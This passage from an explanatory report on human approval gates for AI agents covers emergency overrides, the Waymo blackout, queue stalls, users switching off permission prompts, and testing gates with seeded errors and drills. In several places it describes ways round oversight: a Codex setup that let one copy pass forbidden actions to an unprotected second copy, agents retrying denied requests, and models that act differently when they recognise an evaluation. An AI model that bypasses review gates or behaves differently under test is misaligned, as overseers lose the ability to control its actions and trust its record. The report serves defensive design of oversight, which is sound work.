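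NIST also describes emergency accounts, which staff can activate in a crisis without the normal authorisation. The system should disable or remove these automatically after a set period, rather than at an administrator's convenience. Accounts of last resort, kept for events such as a network failure, don't expire. An organisation needs to know which kind it has, because an override that never expires lets people bypass review indefinitely.

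HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health information, is less specific. Its Security Rule requires organisations to "establish (and implement as needed) procedures" for obtaining necessary electronic records during an emergency, as quoted by the University of Rhode Island. This provision doesn't specify who may use the procedure, how long access lasts or when anyone must review it.

Organisations have to fill in these details themselves. URI's policy requires defined methods of access, with logging and auditing. Under Oklahoma State University's *Emergency Access Procedure* (2005), clinic and financial staff will have another way to reach records. The federal rules may become more detailed, since the US health department proposed changes to the Security Rule in 2025. According to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026), the department expects to publish the changes in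 July 2027.

ONC's *Emergency access* (2025) requires certified health software to let "an identified set of users" reach records in an emergency. The developer attests that its product does this, and the certifying body verifies only that the developer has attested. A hospital should therefore test the function before an emergency.

The HIPAA provision is a limited precedent for AI agents because it concerns obtaining information. A doctor who opens an unconscious patient's record may expose private details, but a delay could be fatal. That doesn't justify letting an agent change or delete the record without approval.

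### How to design an override

Software engineers call this kind of override "breakglass", after fire alarms that people reach by breaking glass. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe a version that completely bypasses the authorisation system. Engineers need it, for example, when a bad update makes that system deny legitimate access on a large scale. A review gate can fail in the same way, and the people who repair it can't depend on its approval.

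Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting breakglass access to very few people, generally the team responsible for keeping the service running. They say breakglass access to Google's network should work only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. They also recommend close monitoring and regular tests.

An agent may ask for an override but should not be able to invoke one, because it could then avoid review by declaring an emergency. For the patch, the on-call engineer is the obvious person to invoke the override. They might be unable to give normal approval because they started the agent or because the gate requires two approvals.

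A second person can sometimes review an action even in an emergency. Google (2024) requires another authorised employee to approve even emergency access to its most security-critical services. The exception is a lockout, when the normal controls would prevent staff from getting in to fix the problem. Google keeps the keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. Emergency approval by a second person seems a better model than a full bypass for any company that always has two qualified people on call, because it speeds up the review while keeping it independent.

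A company with nobody on call could authorise a narrow class of patches in advance. The agent would then be acting without an answer from a reviewer, so the evidence of an emergency has to come from outside the agent, such as a signed warning from the software's maker. The patch should also go to one server first, with a tested way to remove it.

The override should cover one action. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a broader override that bypasses the protection rules and starts all the waiting jobs for a chosen environment, such as the live system. If the urgent patch is waiting alongside three doubtful changes, all four go ahead. GitHub asks for a comment explaining the bypass, and an organisation can prevent its administrators from bypassing the rules.

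A narrow override is also easier to audit. Barrett and colleagues point out that logging that someone opened a general-purpose session doesn't show what they did in it. Releasing the saved request avoids this, because the log already contains the exact action. If the emergency requires wider access, that access should end automatically. At Google, temporary membership of a privileged role typically lasts less than a day.

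When someone uses the override, the gate should immediately alert the human owner and the security team through a channel that neither the agent nor the person using the override can switch off. The alert should include the action, the person, the reason and when any extra access ends. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google requires the reason to refer to an ongoing production emergency. A ticket number is more useful than free text because software can check it. For example, the gate could confirm that the ticket concerns the vulnerability the patch repairs.

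The later review should be due while someone can still limit any damage. For the patch, that probably means the next morning, before other changes make it harder to remove. For a deletion, it means well before the backup expires. Someone other than the person who used the override should check both whether the emergency was real and whether the action worked, because the override can be misused even when the action succeeds. If nobody reviews the action by the deadline, the gate should alert a more senior manager.

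Google manually audits every grant of emergency ("breakglass") access to its most sensitive roles. Barrett and colleagues suggest that other teams review breakglass events at a weekly meeting. Team members know the work, so they may notice when someone keeps opening a resource that person doesn't need. A weekly review works well for spotting patterns, but it is too slow if the action could still be doing harm.

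### When overrides become routine

An organisation should expect few overrides. Barrett and colleagues warn that breakglass use can become routine and that audits of it can become a formality. They say that if a specific task keeps requiring breakglass, the normal system often needs a safer way to do that task. Google uses its audits to find improvements that will reduce the need for emergency access.

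Suppose a company uses its override 20 times a month, 15 of them for weekend security patches. The normal review process is then too slow for those patches, and the company could put a reviewer on duty at weekends or approve a narrow set of patches in advance. If one engineer accounts for most of the uses, and colleagues with similar work rarely need the override, misuse or poor training is the more likely problem.

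The company can also use the cost of frequent overrides to decide whether to pay for another reviewer. If each of the 15 weekend patches carries $1,000 of expected harm and a reviewer would prevent half of that harm, the reviewer would save the company $7,500 a month. A weekend reviewer who costs less than that is worth paying for if they answer within the 11 minutes a patch can wait.

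## How review gates stall and get switched off

A gate can also stall even while its reviewers are at work. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Driverless taxis from Waymo stopped in the streets to wait for answers from remote staff, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

### The Waymo blackout, hour by hour

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car is uncertain and requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant sends advice but doesn't take control of the car. The car waits until the advice arrives, so each request is a small review gate in which the car proposes crossing and the assistant reviews the proposal.

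The times below come from a Waymo filing (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues robotaxi permits, and from the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights begin to fail. By Waymo's account, its cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
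| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which meets a stopped Waymo car on the way. Staff call Waymo's hotline at 17:28 and again at 17:55. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or recall them. |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day. |

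Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

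According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The two numbers can't be combined into a failure rate, because some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and a car that waited five minutes and then crossed may appear in both counts.

The surge also slowed Waymo's phone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's channel for reporting stuck cars therefore failed at the same time as the cars' channel for requesting help. Fallback reviewers can fail in the same way if whatever overloads the first reviewer also overloads them.

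### Why the cars stopped

The requests arrived close together because they had a common cause. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation, each assistant would have handled about nine an hour over those eleven hours. But suppose 210 cars sent requests within the same minute and each request took a minute to answer. Even with all 70 assistants on duty and no cars to help in other cities, the last cars would wait three minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage.

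The assistants also kept answering much the same question. A single decision that the area had lost power could have replaced many of those answers.

Lost connectivity is another possible cause. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* adds that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo itself blames the volume of requests. The cause matters because extra staff can't help a car that has no signal, which instead needs a safe action it can take alone.

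Waiting was also dangerous, because a car stopped in a junction can block a fire engine. Smith argues that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, regulators should arguably class it as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over, instead of level 4, which doesn't. A better design might have the car ask before it reaches the junction, or pull over if no answer comes within a few seconds.

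Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since Waymo kept its service running for almost an hour after the surge began. A Waymo manager later said the company's protocol was to get riders to their destinations first. However, the car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the surge, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction.

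### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let it respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director saying that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. The company has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

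The main remedy is to review less. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during early deployment and says it is now adapting the rule to a larger fleet. The change may well be right, since the cars crossed thousands of dark signals successfully. The best evidence would be how often assistants told a car not to cross, which Waymo's filing doesn't include. If they almost never did, the check caused delay for little benefit.

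Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants more reviewers instead. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls on the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The two remedies are compatible, since cars in a marked region would send fewer requests and backup staff could answer the rest.

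Either remedy is hard to judge without figures that Waymo has kept private. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative cited trade secrets in declining to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company published the number of stops, but SFMTA still couldn't see how long each stop lasted or where it happened. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

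### Other ways work stalls

Reviews of an agent's actions can also stall without any surge. The table lists five ways this can happen. They are deductions from how queues and approvals work, except where the text below names a real case.

| What stalls | Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an owner who has left | The gate still sends them to the old account | Everything sent to one person goes unanswered | Attach ownership to a role, and reassign it when someone leaves |
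| Two tasks that wait for each other | Each reviewer wants the other task approved first | Two old requests that refer to each other | Have one reviewer decide both |
| Low-priority requests | More urgent ones keep arriving | The oldest request keeps ageing while the average looks acceptable | Raise a request's priority as it ages |
| New requests behind resubmitted ones | Agents treat a denial as a reason to try again | Near-identical requests after each denial | Limit the number of attempts |
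| Approved actions | The approval expires before the action runs | Approved requests with no result | Start the clock at the last approval |

The AWS approval team that can't replace its departed members is a version of the first problem. In most organisations, a departed owner will be harder to notice, because the other two reviewers answer nearly every request and the gap appears only when both are away. Comparing the gate's list of owners with the staff directory every night would reveal the departure sooner.

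During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis got stuck in a physical form of circular waiting. Smith noticed that some were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first. He says this is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

In an accounts department, two requests could block each other. One agent asks to pay a supplier, but its reviewer won't approve the payment until the supplier's record contains the new bank details. Another agent asks to update the record, but its reviewer won't approve the change until a payment to the new account has succeeded. Both requests wait, even if the reviewers have plenty of time. An expiry date would end both requests, but the agents might submit them again and recreate the problem. The gate should record what each request is waiting for, so that software can search for loops.

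Averages can hide long delays for low-priority requests. In the running example, suppose 11.5 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can handle twelve, and nine of them are urgent. By the formula for priority queues, urgent requests take an average of 24 minutes to get a decision, and the others take almost eight hours. The overall average is still two hours, as it would be without priorities.

Resubmissions also take up reviewers' time. If agents resubmit every denied request, then

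total requests = new requests / (1 − share denied).

If ten new requests arrive each hour and the reviewer denies 10%, the reviewer gets 11.1 an hour counting resubmissions, and the average time to a decision rises from 30 minutes to 68. If the reviewer denied one request in six, the queue would grow indefinitely. The limits on repeated denials in Codex and Claude Code therefore protect the reviewer's time as well as the user's files.

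When a gate asks two reviewers in turn, the first approval can expire before the second arrives. Suppose the first approval is valid for an hour and the second reviewer takes an average of 30 minutes, with exponentially distributed decision times. About 14% of first approvals will expire, and the first reviewer will have to review those requests again. Starting the hour at the second approval avoids this, provided the gate checks that the facts haven't changed.

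### How users switch off a slow gate

People who find a gate too slow often stop using it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

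Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which has almost the same effect. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Even if they cover only the rule-writers, almost half of that group had in effect removed the gate for shell commands.

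Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This is a weaker measure of risk, since it includes anyone who did so once for a harmless command. The 25% figure could also overstate the danger if some of those sessions ran on disposable machines with nothing valuable on them.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that started a second copy of Codex with its protections off, so the first copy could pass the second any action it wasn't allowed to take itself.

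These figures don't show why people turned the prompts off, but some evidence suggests that interruptions were a cause. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Trębacz and colleagues say that approval requests often make long background sessions impossible. An engineer who wants an agent to work overnight must either find it stalled in the morning or let it run without prompts.

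A gate's real catch rate therefore depends on how many actions still go through it:

overall catch rate = share of dangerous actions reviewed × reviewer's catch rate.

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions they see, but the delay leads users to bypass review for 40% of all dangerous actions. The reviewer then catches 54% overall. A faster reviewer who catches only 70% of those they see would catch 66.5% overall if users bypassed review for 5%. An organisation that measured only the reviewers' accuracy would choose the slower one, who catches fewer dangerous actions overall. An attacker can also cause such delays by flooding reviewers with requests.

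Banning the bypass is probably necessary for payments or production changes. The gate should then hold the only working credentials, so that no one can get around it by changing a settings file. A ban works best together with shorter waits, because if the gate stays slow, people may take the action themselves or move the work to a tool that has no gate.

Auto mode combines the two to some extent. It interrupts users less and ignores allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. However, the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An organisation should test whether they also apply again when repeated blocks return decisions to the user, because they could then let through the kind of command that auto mode had been blocking.

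### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Outages can lead a company to add approvals back. Two sets of incidents at Amazon are the best-known recent example, although Amazon disputes much of the reporting.

The first was a December 2025 interruption to a service that shows AWS customers their costs. The Financial Times linked it to an AI tool. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it called a user error that could occur with any developer tool. It confirmed that it had added mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If the engineer who started an agent can also approve its access as the peer, the review isn't independent.

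In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and stopped shoppers from checking out. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the same newspaper's report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting.

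Amazon denies the reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes an internal document in which a senior vice president announced temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business, about 335 systems. Such a rule could slow every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI. Amazon therefore probably made some changes harder to deploy, but it remains disputed whether it ever required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

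The reported sign-off rule might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes. If the rule covered only AI-written code, it would have missed an engineer acting on an AI's advice. A senior engineer who checked the change against the same outdated wiki might also have approved it. Selecting changes for review by the systems they affect, as the "controlled friction" seems to do, avoids having to decide how much AI help makes a change "AI-assisted". The reviewer still needs evidence from outside the wiki.

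Senior sign-off can also create a new queue. If six engineers each send two changes an hour to one senior colleague, and each review takes five minutes, reviewing fills that colleague's whole hour and the backlog grows without limit. The engineers would then have the same reason to avoid the gate as the users who allowed every "python" command.

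## Testing and monitoring the gate

An organisation that keeps records of its gate can use them to spot an overloaded reviewer or a neglected gate. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Records of ordinary requests show how fast the gate works and where requests get stuck, but not how many dangerous actions reviewers approve by mistake, because nobody has marked those actions as dangerous. To measure that, the organisation has to send test requests whose right answer it already knows. It also has to break parts of the gate on purpose to test the fallbacks, which may otherwise fail the first time anyone needs them.

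### What each measure reveals

In their August 2026 framework for multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues recommend tracking queue age, approvals per hour, time per review, and the rates of escalation, override and seeded-error detection. The table covers most of these and adds the approval rate and the share of requests that expire. The warning signs apply to the running example, in which 80 requests a day go to reviewers who are each available 80% of the time.

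| Measure | What it reveals | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest request | Whether a request is stuck | Older than all the reviewers' time limits combined |
| Time spent per review | Whether reviewers are rushing | The median falls from five minutes to one |
| Approval rate | Whether the requests or the reviewers' standards have changed | A sudden move in either direction |
| Override rate | Whether people ever disagree with the AI reviewer | Zero, although the AI reviewer makes mistakes |
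| Share reaching a fallback reviewer | How often the first reviewer doesn't answer | Well above 20% |
| Share expiring | How often nobody answers | Well above 1% |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | How many dangerous actions reviewers deny | Three misses in the first five |

An alarm on the age of the oldest waiting request is the best way to detect a stall, because averages can hide one. If a request has waited longer than all the time limits combined, the handover between reviewers has failed. The alarm should go to someone other than the reviewer causing the delay. AWS also recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting.

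Time per review is easy to misread because a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it. It helps to also record whether the reviewer opened the relevant documents, such as the invoice for a payment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, compares the median review time with the time available for a decision. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the action shouldn't go through an approval queue.

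The override rate here is how often a person reverses the AI reviewer's recommendation. Emergency overrides should be counted separately. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. If the AI reviewer is wrong on 5% of 80 daily requests, it makes four mistakes a day, and a person who reverses none in a working week has let about 20 mistakes through.

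### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones. A careful reviewer denies nine of the ten and wrongly denies 21 legitimate requests. An inattentive reviewer denies 30 requests at random and most likely catches none of the harmful ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, the same rate as Claude Code's users.

A change in the approval rate is also ambiguous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which participants judged 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests with each of two types of prompt. They approved 66 of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt but only 29 with a prompt that set out the action's consequences. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 110 to 103. The overall approval rate fell from 73% to 55%, mostly because participants caught more unsafe actions, but it would have fallen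 just as far if they had instead refused 44 more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the study couldn't establish that the new prompt's layout helped.

Frequent denials are weak evidence that a gate works well. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial by auto mode, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". But the figure doesn't show how many of those denials were correct. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining denial rates with reviews of individual cases.

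Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing the gate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

### Working a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known-bad request that a tester places among the real ones. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful request arrives about every 12 working days in the running example. Collecting 30 would take a year and a half, and nobody would know about the ones reviewers missed. A tester who seeds one error each working day has 30 in six weeks.

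If a reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when people can stop checking an AI's drafts. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer.

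| Seeded errors | Misses | Miss rate the result supports | Working days at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Below 26% | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | Below 10% | 30 |
| 30 | 3 | Between 2% and 27% | 30 |
| 59 | 0 | Below 5% | 59 |
| 299 | 0 | Below 1% | 299 |

If reviewers miss three of 30 seeded errors, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be one in four. One reviewer might also have made all three misses. If three reviewers each got ten of the errors, that reviewer would have missed 30% and the others none.

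Testing can identify a bad reviewer much sooner than it can confirm a good one. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, has a 98% chance of missing at least three of the first five. A reviewer who catches 90% has about a 1% chance of missing that many. One week is therefore enough to detect a gate that barely works.

The organisation should set the number of seeded errors before the test starts. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 21% chance of catching all 30, so it will be tempting to repeat the test until the reviewer catches every error, which even a poor reviewer would eventually do.

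The seeded errors must also be clearly wrong, or the test will measure differences of opinion. The majority view of the three AI personas in Turan's study matched Turan's own labels only 74% of the time. But if every seeded error is obvious, the test is little help in judging whether reviewers can catch subtle fraud. Reid and colleagues suggest also replaying near misses. They would first have people judge cases from past work with enough time and resources, then compare the results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. If reviewers catch 28 of 30 errors with plenty of time and 20 under a normal workload, the workload accounts for eight of the ten misses, and better training alone won't fix those.

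Real defects provide a further check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people find each defect during review, after review but before production, or in production. If reviewers catch nearly every seeded error but most real defects surface in production, the seeded errors are too easy to find.

A seeded error should usually enter where the agent submits its requests, because a test that starts with the human reviewer covers only the last layer of the gate. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. Those monitors don't hold work for approval, but people may likewise see only a small share of the requests sent to a gate with several automated layers. If an AI reviewer blocks 89% of the seeded errors, though,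 about 270 must enter for 30 to reach the human reviewer, so testers should also send some directly to that person.

### How to seed errors without causing harm

Anthropic's method of changing only the displayed text works for a single prompt on a screen. In a payment gate, the tester can submit a complete test request and add its number to a list that only the executor can read. The executor refuses every request on the list, whatever the reviewer decides. The payment should also name a decoy account that cannot receive money, in case the list fails.

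Jing shows why sandboxing tests and checking for changes after each case are worthwhile. During tests with the sandbox removed, two attack commands reached the live system through an overlooked network path and deleted a protected file. The check after each case detected the change, and Jing restored the file.

The reviewer may also phone the supplier, which would confuse or alarm a real business. It is simpler to use errors that the reviewer can find in the company's own records, such as an account number that differs from the one in the contract. The tester should tell the reviewer about the seeded error as soon as the reviewer decides, so that they don't waste time investigating it, and remove it from the payment totals.

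### How awareness of testing changes reviewers

Airports have run such tests for years. Many project images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Real threats are so rare that screeners get worse at detecting them. The projected images make threats more common and give screeners regular feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

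This means a seeded test improves the performance it measures. One seeded error a day makes bad requests about 13 times as common as in the running example's ordinary traffic, so reviewers probably pay more attention. If the organisation stops seeding after a good result, the catch rate may fall and nobody will notice, so seeding should continue for as long as the gate operates.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In a sample of 600 projected images, screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Reviewers at a payment gate could likewise spot a seeded error if it always arrived at ten o'clock or named a supplier that nobody had heard of. The gate's measured catch rate would then be too high.

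Reviewers' expectations affect how carefully they check. Lijo had an AI reviewer check nine figures in each of a set of short briefs. When Lijo told it that the AI writing the briefs made one-tenth as many mistakes as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used one model and isn't direct evidence about people, but a manager who announces that the agent "almost never gets it wrong" may be causing reviewers to miss more errors.

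Reviewers should probably be told that seeded errors exist but not when they will come. AI reviewers also need seeded errors, and these must be realistic because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. An AI reviewer can judge hundreds of stored cases in a day, and some of those cases should stay hidden from whoever improves it. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

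### Drills for the gate itself

In a drill, the organisation causes a failure on purpose and compares the outcome with the one it wrote down beforehand. The drill should use harmless requests and preferably run on a copy of the system.

| Drill | Result it should produce |
|---|---|
| Make the first reviewer unreachable | The request reaches the fallback reviewer when the time limit ends, with its evidence and history |
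| Make all reviewers unreachable | A payment doesn't run, its request ends by the deadline, and the log records "unanswered" instead of "denied" |
| Switch off the automated reviewer | Nothing runs unreviewed, people get only the urgent requests, and the human owner gets an alert |
| Send 40 requests at once, with an urgent one last | Agents slow down, and the urgent request gets a decision before its deadline |
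| Change one digit of the account number after approval | The executor refuses the payment, and the gate requires a new request |

In the second drill, someone should approve the payment after its request has expired, and the payment should not go through. In the third, testers should turn the automated reviewer back on and check that no held action runs twice. They should also plant an error in the middle of the surge to see whether reviewers start to approve requests without checking them.

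Stopping an agent is also worth practicing. Reid and colleagues warn that shutting down an agent may leave any sub-agents it started running with nobody in charge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests logging these exercises and measuring how long the agents take to stop.

Each drill needs proof that the failure occurred. After a change to Jing's software, one of the benchmark's deliberate faults silently stopped taking effect, and the measured rate of safe blocking fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system was no less safe. Repairing the test restored the rate to 87.5%. At that rate, one fault in eight still didn't end in a block, which would be too many for a gate that holds payments.

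### Defects that only testing found

Jing reports four defects in the system, all found through testing rather than design review. Two were the flaws described earlier, which let a tester swap a file after approval or use an approval twice. In the swap test, two of seven altered files ran and deleted a decoy. The reused approval looked like another passing case until Jing tried to run it again.

A third defect made the gate look safer than it was. A programming error caused every request of two kinds to fail, and the system counted each failure as a denial. A report on blocked attacks would have shown an improvement even though part of the gate had stopped working. Testers can find such a fault by sending known-good requests, which a test of the gate needs as much as it needs seeded errors.

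The fourth defect lost audit records. The log was complete when Jing tested one action at a time, but it lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing simultaneously, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. It would lose fewer on an ordinary day, because agents don't write constantly, but the missing records would come from the busiest moments, when an auditor most needs them. Making the programs take turns and saving each record to disk before writing the next reduced the loss to zero in every repeated test, but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The software also skipped damaged lines when it read the log, so the gate needs a separate count of them.

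Checks also slowed as the log grew. They took 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty log, but finding the oldest of 50,000 records took 676 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system handling a few hundred decisions a day would accumulate that many records within a month or two, so a test on a fresh installation would understate later delays.

These results show that a plausible design can contain faults that appear only when a file is actually deleted or two programs write at once. Design review could still be useful, since Jing worked alone and an outside reader might have spotted some of the defects.

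### An acceptance checklist

Someone who didn't build the gate should run these checks before launch and after every significant change. The numbers are examples, and the human owner should set the actual ones in advance. The seeded-error check takes six weeks at one error a day, so the agent can work with low payment limits until it is done.

1. A high-risk action sent straight to the tool without approval fails.
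2. The gate refuses approval from the request's author and from any agent working on the same task.
3. With the first reviewer unreachable, the request reaches the fallback reviewer within a minute of the time limit.
4. With every reviewer unreachable, no payment runs, and every request ends by its deadline as "unanswered".
5. With the automated reviewer off, no held action runs without another reviewer's approval, and the human owner gets an alert within five minutes.
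6. In a surge of 40 requests, the urgent one gets a decision before its deadline.
7. The executor refuses an action that changed after approval, and refuses to use any approval twice.
8. Reviewers deny all 30 seeded errors and approve at least 28 of 30 known-good requests.
9. Eight programs each write 1,000 numbered records at the same time, and the log contains all 8,000.
10. A stop command halts the agent and all its sub-agents within a minute.
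11. An emergency override alerts the human owner immediately and sets a deadline for the later review.
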